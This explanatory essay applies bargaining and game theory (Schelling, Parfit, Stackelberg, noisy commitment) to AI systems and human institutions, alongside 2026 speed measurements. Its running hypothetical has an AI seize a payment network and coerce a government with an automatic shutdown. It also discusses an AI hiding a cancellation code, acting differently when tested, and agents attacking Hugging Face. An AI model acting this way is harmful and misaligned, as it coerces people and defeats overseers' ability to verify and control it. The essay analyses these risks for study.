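# Thinking speed and commitment races between AI systems and human decision-makers

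## What it means to commit first

In bargaining theory, a party commits by removing or penalising some of its own later options, so that it will act as announced even if doing so later hurts it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in the 1950s with house buyers, trade unions and nuclear powers in mind. It now also applies to advanced AI systems, which may deliberate and act much faster than the governments, companies and courts that deal with them. If speed allows earlier commitments, and earlier commitments win better terms, a fast AI could dictate terms to slower human institutions. Parties who reason this way may all hurry to commit before they learn what the others have done, a situation known as a commitment race.

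Suppose that an AI system runs a country's payment network. It announces that in thirty days it will shut the network down permanently unless the government signs over the power stations that supply its data centres. It also shows that the shutdown is now automatic and that only the government's signature can stop it. The government needs most of those thirty days to take legal advice, consult its ministries and get a bill through parliament. By the time the cabinet first meets, the AI has already committed itself, and the ministers can only sign or lose the network. No one has observed an AI coercing a government in this way.

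The AI here is the first mover because it fixes its choice first. The government is the responder because it chooses after learning of the AI's choice. The AI's commitment is credible if the government has good reason to believe that the AI will carry it out, and the mechanism is meant to provide that reason. Each side's outside option is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The government would have a country without its payment network, and the AI would have whatever remained to it once the network was gone. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to conflict.

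### Why giving up options can help

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from a puzzle about the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Each side would concede ground within that range if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so the logic of the situation gives neither a place to stop. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, and wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If one bargainer visibly loses the ability to concede, only the other still can.

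His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that he will go no higher, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, which is worse than walking away. His claim that he will not pay more is now true, and he need only show the seller the contract to prove it. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, he sells.

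As Schelling points out, the example also has a weakness. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses, in which case the third person collects nothing. If a contract can be renegotiated, the bargaining continues with the other party to the contract. Schelling's remedy is to make renegotiation difficult, for instance by betting with so many people that no seller could bring them all in. An AI would face the same problem if it committed itself by contract, or through an operator who could release it from the commitment.

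Other devices in the essay rely on people and institutions. Union leaders stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that management can see the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less. National representatives issue public statements that would make any concession humiliating. Schelling adds that the strength of such devices is uncertain, that some parties have more access to them than others, and that they can commit a party to a position the other side cannot meet.

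He uses a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance", to describe what all of them do. One party may lose the ability to prevent an accident before the other does. A bargainer who commits arranges to lose that ability first and makes sure the other party knows.

Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), which treats commitment as equivalent to moving first. One player fixes his position, and the other makes the final decision. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) attributes the later growth of non-cooperative game theory partly to the book. He notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten,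 two founders of that theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

### The game of chicken

The size of the advantage is easiest to see in a small game. Two drivers approach each other on a road wide enough for only one car. Each can swerve or drive on. The table lists the value of each outcome to driver A, then to driver B.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
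|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the first case, A and B choose at the same moment and neither can commit. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing strategy if the other didn't. In one equilibrium A drives on and B swerves, and in another B drives on and A swerves. The payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

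There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random with the same odds. If the other driver drives on with probability p, swerving earns 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p on average, and driving on earns 4(1 − p) = 4 − 4p. A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens when p is one third. So each drives on one time in three and earns about 2.67 on average, and they crash one time in nine.

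Now suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the window while B watches. A will drive straight no matter what B does. B gets 2 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so B swerves and A gets 4. Compared with the symmetric equilibrium, A gains about 1.33 and B loses about 0.67. Their combined total rises from about 5.33 to 6 because they no longer crash.

By the same arithmetic, B does better to swerve whenever B puts the chance that A will drive on above one in three. If a crash were worth −7 to B instead of 0, that threshold would fall to one in ten. A doubtful commitment can therefore still make a responder back down when the potential damage is large. In the payment network example, the ministers might have reason to suspect a bluff and still not dare to test it.

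The result depends on two conditions. B has to see the other driver throw out the wheel before B's own choice is final; if both drivers throw out their wheels at once, both get 0. Swerving also has to be better for B than crashing, and this is how the balance of power limits what a driver can win by making a threat.

How much the responder loses also depends on the payoffs. Myerson describes a close relative of chicken in which two players each decide whether to claim an asset. A lone claimant gets its value, say 99, a player who defers gets 0, and if both claim, they fight and each loses 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims 99% of the time, so they nearly always fight, and each averages 0. If one player could commit to claiming, that player would get 99 and the responder would get 0, the same as the responder's average in the symmetric equilibrium. Myerson's own point is about property.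 When both players already believe that one of them owns the asset, the owner claims and the other defers, so a shared expectation can produce the same outcome as a first move without either player having to commit.

The ultimatum game is a simpler setting for the same problem. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing.

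### Warnings and threats

Unlike a driver without a steering wheel, an AI that had kept control of the shutdown would still have a decision to make. Once the government had refused, the AI would have to choose whether to destroy a network that was useful to it as well.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes warnings from threats. If someone says he will do X unless you do Y, he is giving a warning if his doing X would be worse for you but not for him, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of you. An AI service that says it will withdraw from a country where a new tax would make it run at a loss is giving a warning. It would have good reason to leave if the tax passed, and it needs only to show its accounts to be believed. A threat is harder to make believable, because the threatener would do better to back down after a refusal. Schelling had already observed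 that the threatener has no incentive to carry out such an act either before the event or after it, and gains only from having bound himself to it beforehand. Speed and commitment therefore matter for threats in a way they don't for warnings.

Parfit asks what would happen among people who are transparent, meaning unable to deceive each other, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. One of them could profit greatly by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when this harms him. Because the others would see that he meant it, he could demand the largest share of any joint project, or reduce them to slavery by threatening to destroy everyone. They could defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who always disregard threats, even when they know they will suffer for it. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten a threat-ignorer, since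 he would have to carry out the threat and harm himself.

Parfit then puts one of each on a desert island. The threat-fulfiller has a bomb that could blow up the island, and it will go off by itself unless he regularly dials a secret number, so killing him would not help. He forces the other man to work for him by threatening to explode it. He need only leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would not do better by giving in. The slave then visibly makes himself a threat-ignorer, and his slavery ends. But one day the threat-fulfiller forgets about the change, sees a coconut that the other man has just picked, and repeats his usual threat. The threat-ignorer refuses, the threat-fulfiller explodes the bomb, and both die.

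Parfit was asking about rationality. He concludes that it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition, given how wretched his life was and how small the risk, but irrational to act on it over the coconut. For bargaining, the details of the story matter more than this conclusion. The threat-ignorer changed himself second and still won, because the threat-fulfiller had never threatened to punish that change, so committing earlier did not protect the threat-fulfiller. A lapse of memory was then enough to cause the disaster, without malice or miscalculation, even though each man's disposition had been worth having.

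In an appendix, Parfit works out what happens as these dispositions spread. A threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and gains nothing once everyone does. Someone who only ignores threats avoids being exploited but never ends up better off than he started. It can be better for each person to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever the others do, yet worse for everyone if all do. Parfit thought the risk of a fatal meeting was small among fully transparent people. He also noted that real people are partly opaque, and that someone who accepts a small loss to look resolute has not shown that he would accept a great one.

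### Speed, order and advantage

The claim that a fast AI could dictate terms to a slow government contains three questions with different kinds of evidence behind them.

Whether the AI is in fact faster has to be measured, and the answer may depend on which step is timed. An AI may draft a demand in seconds and still need weeks to gain control of something worth threatening. The government spends its weeks mostly on consultation and procedure.

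Deciding faster does little to help an AI commit first unless it can bind itself and prove that it has done so. Slowness can help a party do both. Schelling describes American negotiators whose position is fixed by law when Congress clearly will not meet again before the talks end. Their partners can see that they are unable to concede. A government in that position has committed before the AI makes any demand, whereas an AI that can revise its plans in a second has to persuade others that it won't. The AI also gains nothing from setting a deadline so short that parliament can't vote in time, because the government then couldn't yield even if it wanted to. According to Schelling, obstinacy protects a threatened party only if that party shows it before the other side has committed itself to the threat.

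Schelling wrote that the contest is "not like a foot race that goes to the fastest", because the rules of the game don't award the win to whoever commits first. A commitment works only by changing what the responder expects, and the responder still chooses. The buyer's commitment fails if the seller is angry enough to keep his house out of spite. The ministers in the payment case might refuse because they foresee another demand the month after, and the AI would then have bound itself to destroy its own network.

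## How much faster AI systems are than people and institutions

Early estimates of the speed gap were enormous. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example was a brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day and experience an hour-long cabinet meeting as lasting more than a century.

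No one has built such an emulation. The AI systems of 2026 work differently, and their speed advantage is much smaller. Its size depends on whether one times the production of words, the completion of a whole task, or an institution's reaction to an event.

### From tokens to words a minute

Language models produce tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model that produces 100 tokens a second therefore writes about 4,500 words a minute. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so the model writes about 19 times as fast as an adult reads.

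The most capable models are slower than this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since followed it with a newer version. Artificial Analysis, a company that times and scores AI models, lists its speed as 45 to 49 tokens a second in *GPT-6 Astra*. The company's Korean page lists 71 for the same model, so a single number for a model's speed can be off by half or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

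Some companies build models or chips specifically for speed. The agency Digital Applied (2026) got 525 tokens a second from Qwen 3 on Cerebras chips in its own tests in April 2026. Inception claims 1,009 tokens a second for its model Mercury 2, but AI := Driven (2026) reported that independent tracking put it nearer 655.

| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
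| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 2,100 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 2,400 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 132 | 5,900 | 25 |
| Qwen 3 on Cerebras chips | 525 | 23,600 | 98 |
| Mercury 2, independent figure | 655 | 29,500 | 123 |

Using reading speed for the comparison favors people, because they write far more slowly than they read. But people do much of their thinking without words, and there is no agreed way to convert tokens into minutes of human thought. The table gives a rough speed ratio of between ten and a hundred, while Bostrom's ratios start at 10,000.

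### How long reasoning uses up the advantage

Many current models reason in writing before they answer. The time this takes, T, is close to N × t, where N is the number of tokens and t is the time per token. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to measure thinking time in tokens. For Astra, t is about a fiftieth of a second at every setting, and only N changes.

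How soon an AI system starts to answer depends heavily on how much it reasons first. Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and after about 200 seconds at its highest. In 200 seconds it can write about 9,000 tokens, which a person would need nearly half an hour to read. Digital Applied found that reasoning made the wait for the first token 5 to 30 times longer across the leading models.

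The same holds for whole tasks. Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of professional, scientific and programming tasks. Astra averages 3.1 minutes a task at its lowest setting and scores 43. At the "high" setting it averages 8 minutes and scores 55. The maximum setting raises the score only to 57 but takes 19.2 minutes a task. An AI that hurried to bind itself at the lowest setting would risk a premature commitment, made before it had learned or thought enough to choose well.

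### Finished work

The best-documented case of 2026 for a whole task is a software rewrite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move Bun, his program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old code ran to 535,496 lines, and the job took 11 days. Sumner estimates in *The Rustification of Bun* that a small team would need a full year to do it by hand, and he puts the cost at about $165,000. On that estimate, the AI was about 33 times faster in calendar time. However, the estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

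According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude translated the code in about two days. None of it compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. Together, these two stages took less than a quarter of the 11 days. At the peak rate of about 1,300 lines a minute, the million lines of new code would have taken under 13 hours.

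Sumner was one of the slower parts of the process. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the output by hand for bugs, and prompted Claude to change the procedure when he found them. The job also suited an AI unusually well. Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, so the copies could find their mistakes without asking anyone, and no outsider had to agree to anything.

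METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes "time horizons", which people often quote as if they were speeds. A horizon of five hours means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a human expert five hours. It doesn't measure how long the model takes, which may be far less. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and warns that it isn't precise. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

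METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says only that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Someone who has to run the agent twice and check both results loses part of that gain. Artificial Analysis puts the ratio at about 100 for certain professional tasks, but a person still has to read the finished draft and decide what to do with it. Some work also remains slow in absolute terms. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75.

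### What parallel copies add

Sixty-four copies of a model at Astra's rate would together write about 135,000 words a minute. How much sooner they finish depends on how far the work divides. Suppose a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest splits evenly among N copies. The job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 64 copies finish it about 8.8 times sooner than one copy, and no number of copies can make it ten times sooner. Translating Bun divided well because different copies could take different files. Even so, Sumner had to split the work among four separate versions of the code to get an acceptable pace.

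An AI preparing to put pressure on a government could use copies of itself to study every relevant law, ministry and weak point at once. Copies help less with the commitment itself, which is a single decision that all of them must keep. If any copy can still call off a threatened shutdown of the payment network, the AI hasn't bound itself. Copies of one model also tend to share its mistakes, so even if a thousand of them agree that a demand is wise, that is weak evidence that it is.

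### When the world keeps moving

Bun's source code did not change while Claude worked on it, and most tests of language models also pause while the model thinks. Researchers who keep the test running while the model thinks get very different results.

For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, and ran them at several speeds. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them at normal speed, 48% when they ran 16 times slower, and 75% when each game froze until the model acted. Only the timing changed, so slowness must account for most of the failures at normal speed. More reasoning raised the pass rate from 58% to 75% in the frozen games, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. One of the researchers, also new to the games, tried 20 and passed 9.

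A weaker model can beat a stronger one by responding faster. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options in about half a second. Sol did better in five of six games when the games paused while it responded. When the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

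Wen and colleagues showed how the slow models fail, using games that moved on each time the model had written a set number of tokens. A planning agent, which thought at length before acting, scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens between moves and 0.05 when it had 4,000. In one game it steered a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. At Astra's rate, 4,000 tokens take about 85 seconds, so a model that reasons at length can fall behind even a situation that changes every minute or two. A second agent, which thought only briefly, kept pace easily, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

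The fastest system therefore does not always do best. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, had models of different sizes trade shares in a simulation that gave better prices to faster traders. A large model that answered in 713 milliseconds did best, gaining 26.5%, while a model half its size answered in 386 milliseconds and lost 7%. They used a single day's prices for two companies, so the pattern deserves more weight than the percentages. In *Street Fighter*, a fighting game, they found no benefit in answering faster than about 200 milliseconds, because the characters can perform only about five actions a second. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) reports a similar split on streams of text, where the GPT-6 models lost points mainly because their answers were late, while Jev's were mainly wrong.

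If a parliament needs three weeks to pass a bill, an AI that could decide what to demand in a second would gain almost nothing over one that took an hour. The fighting game limits the value of speed in the same way, but on a much shorter timescale.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison with people that is closer to a dispute with a government. The study gave 27 people and a range of models the same timed tasks. In games, the people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On web tasks, such as winning an auction under a price limit before bidding closed, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and the people 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think the people lost time working out unfamiliar rules. Officials with legal training would presumably do better than volunteers recruited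 online, but a bargaining AI would still have the advantage in absorbing rules and documents against a deadline.

Slow models can also do their thinking in advance and leave a faster mechanism to act. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write code, it produced scripts that monitored the screen and clicked within 200 milliseconds, and its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. Pan and colleagues had Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. Software that sets prices in online shops also reacts quickly because the thinking was done beforehand, and governments can use automatic safeguards that run at machine speed.

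AI systems' present weakness under time pressure may come partly from training. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on games that paused until it acted, and it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. When they trained the same model against a clock that gradually sped up, it lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on a new one. This weakness may therefore not last, though they tested only two simple games.

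### How long institutions take to notice

Institutions take days or weeks to react. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In a week, one copy of Astra writing without a break would produce about 21 million words.

The other case involved access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

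Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, and incidents that no one has noticed can't be included. The dates also don't separate the time it took someone to notice from the time it took to pass the news on. Neither incident was a bargaining commitment, and neither shows how long a government would take to answer a demand.

In coercion, a delay in noticing the AI matters mainly before it makes a demand, because it has to tell its target about a threat for the threat to work. An AI that went unnoticed for 84 days could spend them gaining control of something worth threatening. Once it made its demand, the remaining delay would be in the government's response, and some responses are faster than others. An engineer on duty may be able to cut a connection in minutes, even if passing the law that the AI demands would take a month.

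### Steps that don't speed up with thought

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a plan that consists of thinking. Concrete still takes just as long to set, goods to arrive, and cells in an experiment to grow. Suppliers, banks and courts still reply only when their staff get to the request. Bostrom recognized part of this when he wrote that a very fast mind would see the outside world as moving in slow motion and would prefer to work with digital things.

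Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If 24 days of a 30-day plan are spent waiting for other people and for physical work, thinking 100 times faster shortens the plan to just over 24 days, and thinking a million times faster saves less than another hour and a half.

The AI in the payment network example would face these delays more than once. It might have to wait for a contract, a software update or a careless employee before it controlled the network. Then it would have to prove its commitment to the government's engineers, who would want to inspect the mechanism and would work at human speed.

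## When moving first pays: results from game theory

A party is the first mover only if the responder learns of its choice before acting, no matter how quickly the party decided. An AI that settles on a demand in a millisecond but tells nobody has not moved first. A parliament can spend two years on a law and still move first, provided the AI reads the law before it acts. Moving first does not always help. In chicken it raises driver A's payoff from about 2.67 to 4, but in some other games the responder does better, and in a few the first mover always loses.

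### Leading on quantity, following on price

The classic case for moving first comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms that each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price of their product is 120 minus the total they produce, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. Now suppose one firm builds a plant that can only produce 60, and the other sees the plant before deciding. The second firm's best reply is to produce 30. The price falls to 30, the first firm earns 1,800 and the second earns 900. Economists call the first firm a Stackelberg leader.

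The leader gains from moving first only because its rival cuts output in response. If the rival had stayed at 40, the price would have been 20 and the leader would have earned 1,200, less than it would have earned by producing 40 itself. If both firms build the large plant, the price drops to zero and neither earns anything. In *Endogenous price leadership*, Van Damme and Hurkens (2004) call a fight over the leader's role a Stackelberg war.

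Firms that compete by setting prices prefer to go second. Take two shops with similar products and no costs. Each sells 100 − p + 0.8r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they choose at the same time, both charge about 83. A shop that goes first charges about 103, because it knows its rival will respond by raising its price too. The rival raises its price only to about 91 and takes some of the leader's customers.

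| | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, chosen together | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Quantities, first firm leads | 1,800 | 900 |
| Prices, chosen together | 6,944 | 6,944 |
| Prices, first firm leads | 7,206 | 8,313 |

Both shops gain when one of them sets its price first, but the follower gains more. Van Damme and Hurkens credit this finding to Esther Gal-Or's 1985 work and two later papers. A shop with much faster software could set its price first every morning and still earn less than a rival that waited. This is one reason fast sellers may prefer to commit to a rule for responding.

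If both firms would rather set their price second, one of them still has to go first. Van Damme and Hurkens modeled two firms that could each set a price early or wait to see the other's price. They assumed that firms unsure of what the other will do settle on the less risky arrangement. The firm with higher costs gains more from waiting, so the firm with lower costs ends up going first. Amir and Stepanova, in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, found that a firm with a large enough cost advantage does better by going first than second. Neither result depends on which firm can decide sooner.

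A first move can also reveal what the first mover knows. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, again considered firms that choose quantities, but gave them private information about demand. The follower can infer what the leader knows from its output, so the leader produces less than it otherwise would, to suggest that demand is low. The follower can nearly always work out the truth anyway, and in a wide range of cases it ends up better off than the leader. An AI's opening demand could similarly reveal, for example, which systems it controls and how badly it needs the power stations.

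### Matching pennies and the value of staying unpredictable

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. A player who visibly commits to heads loses every time. An AI would be in the same position if it announced which of two networks it was going to attack and the government could defend only one.

Committing to a random method of choosing does no such harm. A player who announces that a fair coin toss will decide still breaks even on average, as in the simultaneous game, as long as the result stays hidden from the responder. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved more generally that a leader who can commit to any mixture of strategies has equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, at least as high as in the simultaneous game. Airports and patrol services use this idea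 when they randomise guards' schedules and let attackers learn the odds.

Penalty kicks in football resemble matching pennies. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks*, with a humanoid robot as the kicker and a four-legged robot as the goalkeeper. Half a second before contact, the side of the shot could be predicted with about 92% accuracy. But the kicker could still send the ball to either side until about 0.29 seconds before contact, so a goalkeeper that moved during the fifth of a second in between could be fooled. Against scripted feints, goalkeepers that waited saved 74% of shots, while those that acted on their early prediction saved 50%.

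Waiting also had a drawback. Against a kicker that reacted to the goalkeeper, waiting raised the accuracy of the goalkeeper's predictions from 37% to 73%, but saves rose only from 24.0% to 24.6%. A goalkeeper with a better predictor was about as accurate and saved 47% of shots, presumably because it knew where the ball was going early enough to reach it. A responder benefits from information only while it can still act on it, which will matter for governments as well.

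### Committing to only part of a plan

A government may see only some of what an AI has done. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) analyses this situation using a leader who can build a reputation only for the visible part of its behaviour. In the paper's example, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | A | B |
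|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row a gives the leader the highest payoff whichever column the follower picks. If nobody can commit, the leader picks a, the follower answers with B, and the leader gets 2. A leader with full commitment can commit to picking a and b half the time each. Both columns are then equally good for the follower. Conitzer follows the usual convention that the follower settles such ties in the leader's favour, so the follower picks A and the leader averages 6.5.

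If the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d, the leader's promise to pick b becomes worthless, because the leader would always do better by picking a undetected. The leader's best outcome is then 3.5, which it gets by splitting its choices between a and d while the follower splits between A and B. The leader can keep to d because, against that split, c would give it the same payoff.

Which options the follower can tell apart matters more than the amount of information it has. Suppose instead that the follower can recognise option a but can't tell b, c and d apart. It still sorts four options into two groups, yet the leader gets the full 6.5. The leader can promise to pick option a half the time, because the follower can check that. The rest of the time it picks b without needing to be checked, because b gives it a higher payoff than c or d once the follower has chosen A. So a leader's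 payoff can rise from 3.5 to 6.5 when one particular temptation becomes visible to the follower, and can stay low if the follower sees only the parts of the plan it would have believed anyway.

### When the responder might be misinformed

Even a complete view of the first move can contain mistakes. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, asked what happens when the responder sees the first mover's choice with slight noise, and concluded that the advantage of moving first disappears. His example is a small version of Stackelberg's quantity game. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

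| | Follower produces a small amount | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a large amount** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader produces the normal amount, because that gives it a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower does the same, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly before choosing, the leader produces the large amount. The follower then cuts back, because that gives it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5.

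Suppose now that the follower sees only a report of the leader's choice, and that the report is right 99 times in 100. Both sides can no longer be certain that the leader will produce the large amount. A follower who was certain of this would treat a report of normal output as an error and cut back anyway. The leader would then produce the normal amount, because doing so would earn it 6 instead of 5, and the follower's certainty would be mistaken.

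If both sides are instead certain of normal output, the follower dismisses any report of a large amount as an error and produces the normal amount, so the leader has no reason to produce more. This is the outcome of the simultaneous game, and it is the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises. The same is true even if the report is right 999,999 times in a million. As long as the follower is certain of what the leader will do, no report changes its output, and the leader gains nothing by moving first.

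Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which the players randomise. When reports of the leader's output are 99% accurate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader produces the large amount 99% of the time and the normal amount 1% of the time. The small chance that the leader has not committed gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the reports. A report of normal output is as likely to be true as false, because the leader produces the normal amount as often as reports are wrong. The follower cuts back after every report of a large amount and about half the reports of a normal amount. On average the leader earns about 4.99, almost the 5 it would get if the follower saw everything.

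According to Turocy, this equilibrium exists as long as the report is at least 75% accurate. At 75%, the leader's average payoff is still 4.5, but just below that, only the simultaneous outcome remains, which is worth 4. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) extended the reply to games with more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. They showed that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise always has a close counterpart in the game with a little noise.

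At 99% accuracy, theory therefore allows both answers, because Bagwell's equilibrium exists alongside the one that favours the leader. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players choose between equilibria, which predicts the leader's. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested a similar game on 120 economics students. First movers hid their choice in an envelope and drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the report on the outside was true. With a 1% error rate, 19 of the 20 first movers chose the leader's strategy by the fifth round. With a 10% error rate, 7 of 20 chose it in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In a longer session with other students, 9 of 11 chose it in the tenth round.

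The responders mostly trusted the report. When it indicated that the first mover had committed, they acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases, and first movers learned to count on this. The result is good evidence against Bagwell's prediction for people with some practice at the game. However, the report's errors came from a draw of chips that no first mover could rig, and a mistake cost a student a few marks.

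Checking a commitment can also cost something. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the leader's advantage vanishes in many standard games when the follower must pay a small fee to see the leader's action, even if the fee buys a perfect view of it. A follower who is already sure of what the leader did has no reason to pay, and without that check the leader has no reason to keep to the commitment. The advantage returns if the players are not perfectly rational.

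### Why noise matters less in chicken

In Bagwell's example, the leader's preferred outcome is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so noise can eliminate it. In Chicken, however, both outcomes where one driver swerves and the other drives on are equilibria of the simultaneous game, and both remain equilibria with noise. A may therefore still win, but is no longer guaranteed to. If B is sure that A will drive on, B swerves whatever B sees, and A has no reason to change course. If B is sure that A will swerve, B can dismiss a glimpse of A throwing out the steering wheel as a mistake and drive on.

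A guarantee returns once B has even a slight doubt that A will swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, B should swerve if the chance that A will drive on is above one in three. Suppose B starts out almost sure that A will swerve, then sees evidence of a commitment that is right 99% of the time. This evidence multiplies the odds that A will drive on by 99, which is enough to make B swerve if B originally gave A even a 0.6% chance of driving on. No real cabinet is certain enough of an AI's intentions to disregard evidence this reliable.

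The harder problem for an AI is to supply evidence of this quality. The errors in these models are accidental, but a bluffing AI would cause them on purpose. If an uncommitted AI could produce equally convincing evidence half the time, the evidence would only double the odds that A was committed. It could then change B's choice only if B already thought there was at least a 20% chance that A was committed. If a bluffer could always produce such evidence, it would not change the odds at all.

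### Can an AI bind itself by changing its code?

A person who swears never to give in can still have second thoughts. An AI could commit itself by rewriting its own program so that giving in is no longer possible, but this would not make the government believe that the AI is committed.

The ministers receive a statement that the AI has altered itself, perhaps with a file attached. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and engineers can't tell from those numbers whether it will keep a promise. They could test the altered system, but a system that predicts a test may behave differently during it than it would otherwise. They would also need to know that the file matches the program now running, that no unaltered copy exists elsewhere, and that the AI can't change itself back.

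A shutdown with a secret cancellation code looks exactly like a shutdown without one. Keeping the code has no downside for the AI and could save a network that it also uses, so an AI that can keep one undetected has good reason to. Conitzer's analysis therefore suggests that, in the meantime, the ministers should expect the AI to have a way to cancel the shutdown and should give little weight to its claim that it doesn't.

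*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) mentions trusted hardware and cryptography as research areas that may help with commitment problems. Trusted hardware is a chip that can certify which program it is running. This would show whether the file matches that program, but not what a program as complicated as a language model will do in thirty days, or whether another machine can overrule it.

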